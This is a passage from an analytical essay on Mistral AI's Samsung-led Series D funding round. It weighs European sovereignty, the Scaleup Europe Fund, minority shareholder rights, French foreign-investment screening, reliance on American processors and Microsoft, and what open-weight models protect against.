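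A similar order from Washington could not have switched off a Mistral model running on a customer's own servers in Europe. Mistral is a French company, so French and EU law would still govern it if Samsung bought shares. But for customers in Seoul or Chicago, Mistral is a foreign supplier that must obey a foreign government, so their best protection is having a copy of the model.

### Korean capital instead of American capital

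Supporters also argue that Mistral needs a lot of money and that Europe has too little of it. According to Mistral's policy paper, Europe accounts for 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States. In RTL's *Mistral face aux géants américains de l'IA* (2026), the economist François Lenglet presents the race with the US and China as a question of European sovereignty. If the alternative to Samsung is more American money, a Korean lead investor would make Mistral's ownership more varied. Unlike the United States, South Korea is not home to Nvidia or Mistral's largest competitors.

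The Next Web takes this view. It contrasts the manufacturers that led Mistral's last two rounds with "the American venture stack" and concludes that Mistral's capital structure "now matches the argument". That goes too far, because at least nine of the 23 named investors in the Series D are American, including the co-lead PSG Equity. Samsung's money reduced the amount Mistral needed from American investors but did not replace them.

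ASML's 2025 investment fitted the European argument better, because ASML is Dutch and EU law governs both companies. Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, called it "a bet on the future of a sovereign tech ecosystem" in the centre's *Mistral emerges as last, best hope for European AI contender* (2025).

### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The round's other co-lead is the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that fast-growing technology companies would not have to look outside Europe for large investments. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in 2025. The European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund* lists the risks the fund should reduce, including "strategic dependency, company relocation, foreign control, and talent outflow". The fund makes investments of around €100 million or more, whereas the EU's existing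 scheme for such companies invests at most €30 million.

The Commission has committed €1 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The other founding investors are mostly large private institutions and foundations, including Denmark's Novo Holdings, Spain's CriteriaCaixa and Santander, Germany's Allianz and the Dutch pension fund ABP. Denmark's state investment fund, EIFO, is also a founder. None of the founders is French, according to ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund*, although one of the fund's first big investments was in a French company.

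The €5 billion that newspapers usually give as the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund is a target. When the European Commission completed the legal work on 4 August, it said fundraising would continue (*Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments*, 2026). Investors from outside Europe may be able to join later, so even this fund might not stay wholly European.

EQT won the right to manage the Scaleup Europe Fund in an open competition that closed in February 2026. Global Relay's *Swedish EQT set to lead EU's Scaleup Europe Fund* reports that the shortlist included firms from Britain, Sweden and France. The board of the European Innovation Council's fund confirmed the choice on 18 May. EQT (2026), which manages €269 billion, said it would also invest a significant amount of its own money in the Scaleup Europe Fund. EQT makes the investment decisions on commercial grounds. The Commission takes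 part in governance on the same terms as the other investors but does not choose the companies.

The Commission therefore has little direct say over Mistral. If the fund invested €500 million, a tenth of its target, it would own

€500 million ÷ €21 billion = 2.4%.

Since the Commission supplies a fifth of the target amount, its indirect share would be about 0.5%. Most private equity funds also have to sell their investments eventually to pay back their own investors. The best offer for the Mistral shares may then come from outside Europe.

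Luxembourg also invested in the round, as did Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. Their investments give both governments a reason to care what happens to Mistral, which may help the company more in a political dispute than their shareholder votes would.

The European Innovation Council describes the fund's aim as supporting "major, European-led funding rounds", but Samsung led this one. That is an awkward start for the fund, though it could hardly have replaced Samsung and the other investors. Paying for the whole €3 billion round would have committed 60% of its €5 billion target to one company before it had raised the full amount.

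### What the critics say

Frédéric Dulin argues in Atlantico that Mistral's capital, processors and distribution remain "largely foreign" (*L'IA souveraine en location*, or "sovereign AI for rent", 2026). Boero asks on the French technology site Clubic whether Mistral is still a French company, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors, and how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital (*Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, 2026).

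Critics could quote one of Mistral's own supporters, Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts, who said in Mistral's August announcement of its data-centre plans, "Innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe." Four weeks later, Mistral announced that its lead investor was Korean. Mistral clearly falls short of Sichel's standard, but so would any AI developer that buys Nvidia processors.

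Dulin's three complaints need different answers. Foreign capital matters if it gives foreigners control over Mistral, while reliance on foreign processors matters even if Europeans own every share. Distribution through Microsoft matters to the customers who use it, but they can usually get the same models directly from Mistral.

### What a minority shareholder can control

Samsung cannot own more than 14.3% of Mistral from this round, which is far too little to outvote everyone else. But minority investors in private companies often negotiate rights that go beyond their votes:

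- A board seat lets the investor take part in major decisions, such as hiring a new chief executive. One director can argue with the others but can't overrule them. Some investors get only an observer, who attends without voting.
- A veto lets the investor block particular actions, such as selling the company, issuing shares that rank above its own or changing the articles of association.
- Information rights entitle the investor to accounts, budgets and sometimes regular reports on the business.

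A veto over a sale would matter most for Mistral's independence. Samsung could use it to stop an American company from buying Mistral, which many French politicians would welcome. It could also block a European buyer, or use the veto to bargain for something else. A right of first refusal, which lets an investor match any outside offer, would have a similar effect because buyers don't like to spend months preparing a bid that another investor can simply match.

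Samsung has announced none of these rights. A lead investor who puts in a large sum normally gets some information rights and protection against unfavourable new share issues, so Samsung probably has those. It would have had little reason to hide an advisory seat like ASML's, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

Samsung's possible access to information could be a more practical problem than its voting rights. Mistral adapts models to its customers' confidential data, and some of those customers may compete with Samsung in chips, phones or displays. A rival chipmaker might worry that Samsung would learn about its plans through Mistral, even if the contracts forbade this. If such companies chose other suppliers, Mistral would become more dependent on Samsung, even if Samsung never used its shareholder rights.

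Samsung could also gain influence in later funding rounds, because an investor that can easily afford to invest another large sum has a strong position when Mistral is short of cash. The same applies to every large shareholder, so having several protects Mistral better than depending on one.

### French screening of foreign investment

The French economy minister can block or attach conditions to some foreign investments in sensitive sectors, and research on artificial intelligence is on the list. The thresholds depend on where the investor comes from and whether the company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Under the rules that France has applied since January 2024, the following investments need approval:

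| Investor | Unlisted French company | Listed French company |
|---|---|---|
| From outside the EU and European Economic Area | Above 25% of voting rights, or control | Above 10% of voting rights, or control |
| From inside them | Control | Control |

Mistral is unlisted, so the 25% threshold would apply to Samsung. Samsung would stay below it even if its venture arm had bought every new share in the Series B, which can't be true. That older stake would now be about 6% after dilution, and adding the 14.3% maximum from the Series D brings the total to around 20%.

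Unless France has tightened the thresholds since 2024, the size of the stake alone therefore did not require approval. But the thresholds apply to the share of votes, which can differ from the share of capital if some shares carry extra votes. A minority investor can also count as controlling a company if its contractual rights let it determine the company's decisions, though nothing published about the deal suggests Samsung would have such rights.

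A full takeover would be different. In *Préserver Mistral AI* (2025), the French MP Sophia Chikirou warned the economy minister that Apple's reported interest in buying Mistral was a risk to France's technological sovereignty. Apple would have needed the minister's approval to take control of the company. The same requirement prevents a foreign investor from quietly turning a small stake in Mistral into full ownership.

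If Mistral goes public, the screening threshold for investors from outside Europe would fall to 10%. But screening covers purchases of companies and shares, while the critics' other complaints are about contracts. France's rules did not give the government a similar say over how many processors Mistral buys from Nvidia or how much computing capacity it rents to Microsoft.

### American processors and an American customer

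The critics' strongest argument is about Mistral's hardware. According to StorageNewsletter, its data centre at Les Ulis uses Nvidia's GB300 systems, Dell's server racks and Vast Data's data software, all from American companies. *Mistral AI's €3B Series D Makes It Europe's Sovereign AI Champion* (Park, 2026) calls this a paradox in Mistral's foundation. Park appears to be an AI persona, but StorageNewsletter's list of equipment supports the point.

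The new money won't remove this dependence and will probably increase it at first. Mensch told Euronews (2026) that Mistral's long-term plan is "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". Mistral would then no longer need to rent computing power from American cloud companies, which could raise their prices or give other customers priority. But it would still depend on American companies for the processors in its new data centers.

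Building its own data centers is still better for Mistral than renting capacity, which it could lose at once if Microsoft or another cloud company ended a contract. If Nvidia stopped selling to France, the processors Mistral already owned would keep working, but it would have trouble replacing broken ones and could not expand, so it would gradually fall further behind.

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China since 2022. A similar ban on France seems unlikely, but the June order on Anthropic's models also applied to foreigners from allied countries. Neither European ownership nor Samsung's stake would protect Mistral from such a ban. Samsung could help later if it manufactured a processor for Mistral, though American export rules can also cover chips made abroad with American technology.

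Mistral depends on Microsoft in a different way, because Microsoft is a paying customer. The exact value of their contract is undisclosed, but if it were worth $2 billion over five years, Mistral would receive an average of $400 million a year, as much as Sacra estimated for its total annual recurring revenue in January 2026. A customer that size can demand lower prices or special treatment when the contract comes up for renewal, even if it owns few shares.

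Customers who use Mistral's models through Microsoft's cloud are still exposed to American law. Microsoft has to obey American orders, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can demand data it controls even when that data is stored in Europe. Running the model on Azure Local without an outside connection would avoid much of this exposure.

### Which dependence open weights remove

Once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back remotely. This is the best answer Mistral has to the worries about June, and it doesn't depend on who owns the company. The protection is narrower than some of the marketing suggests, though:

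| Event | Mistral model on the customer's own servers | Mistral's hosted service | Closed American model used online |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US cuts off foreign users of American models | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops |
| A new owner shuts down Mistral's service | Keeps working | Stops | Not affected |
| The US stops exporting processors to Europe | Keeps working on existing machines | Keeps working, but can't grow | Probably not affected |
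| Mistral stops training new models | Keeps working, but becomes outdated | Becomes outdated | Not affected |

The first column assumes that the licence lets the customer keep using the model. This is rarely a problem for the fully open models. A company that pays for a restricted model needs to check what happens when the contract ends, because having the files doesn't give it the right to use them.

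Customers of the hosted service get less, because even if they choose processing in Europe, Mistral's August announcement allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the region. That may be acceptable for most companies, but it doesn't fully meet Mistral's standard that data stays inside the customer's organisation.

Other developers offer open weights too. Techzine disputes Mistral's claim to be the only company that offers everything from models to computing capacity, pointing out that Google does too, with Gemma as its open-weight model. A European bank that had downloaded Gemma would also be able to keep running it through an order like the one in June. Mistral's advantage is that its next model would come from a company under European law, whereas the US government could stop Google from releasing its next one to foreigners.

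Z.ai can't switch off the copy of GLM-5.2 that Mistral hosts, but Mistral can't make Z.ai publish a successor. If Z.ai stopped releasing models, Mistral's customers would be left with an ageing one. The same would happen with Mistral's own models if Mistral ran out of money to train new ones. Samsung's investment would help most by paying for new models that European customers can keep, even though Mistral would train them on American processors.
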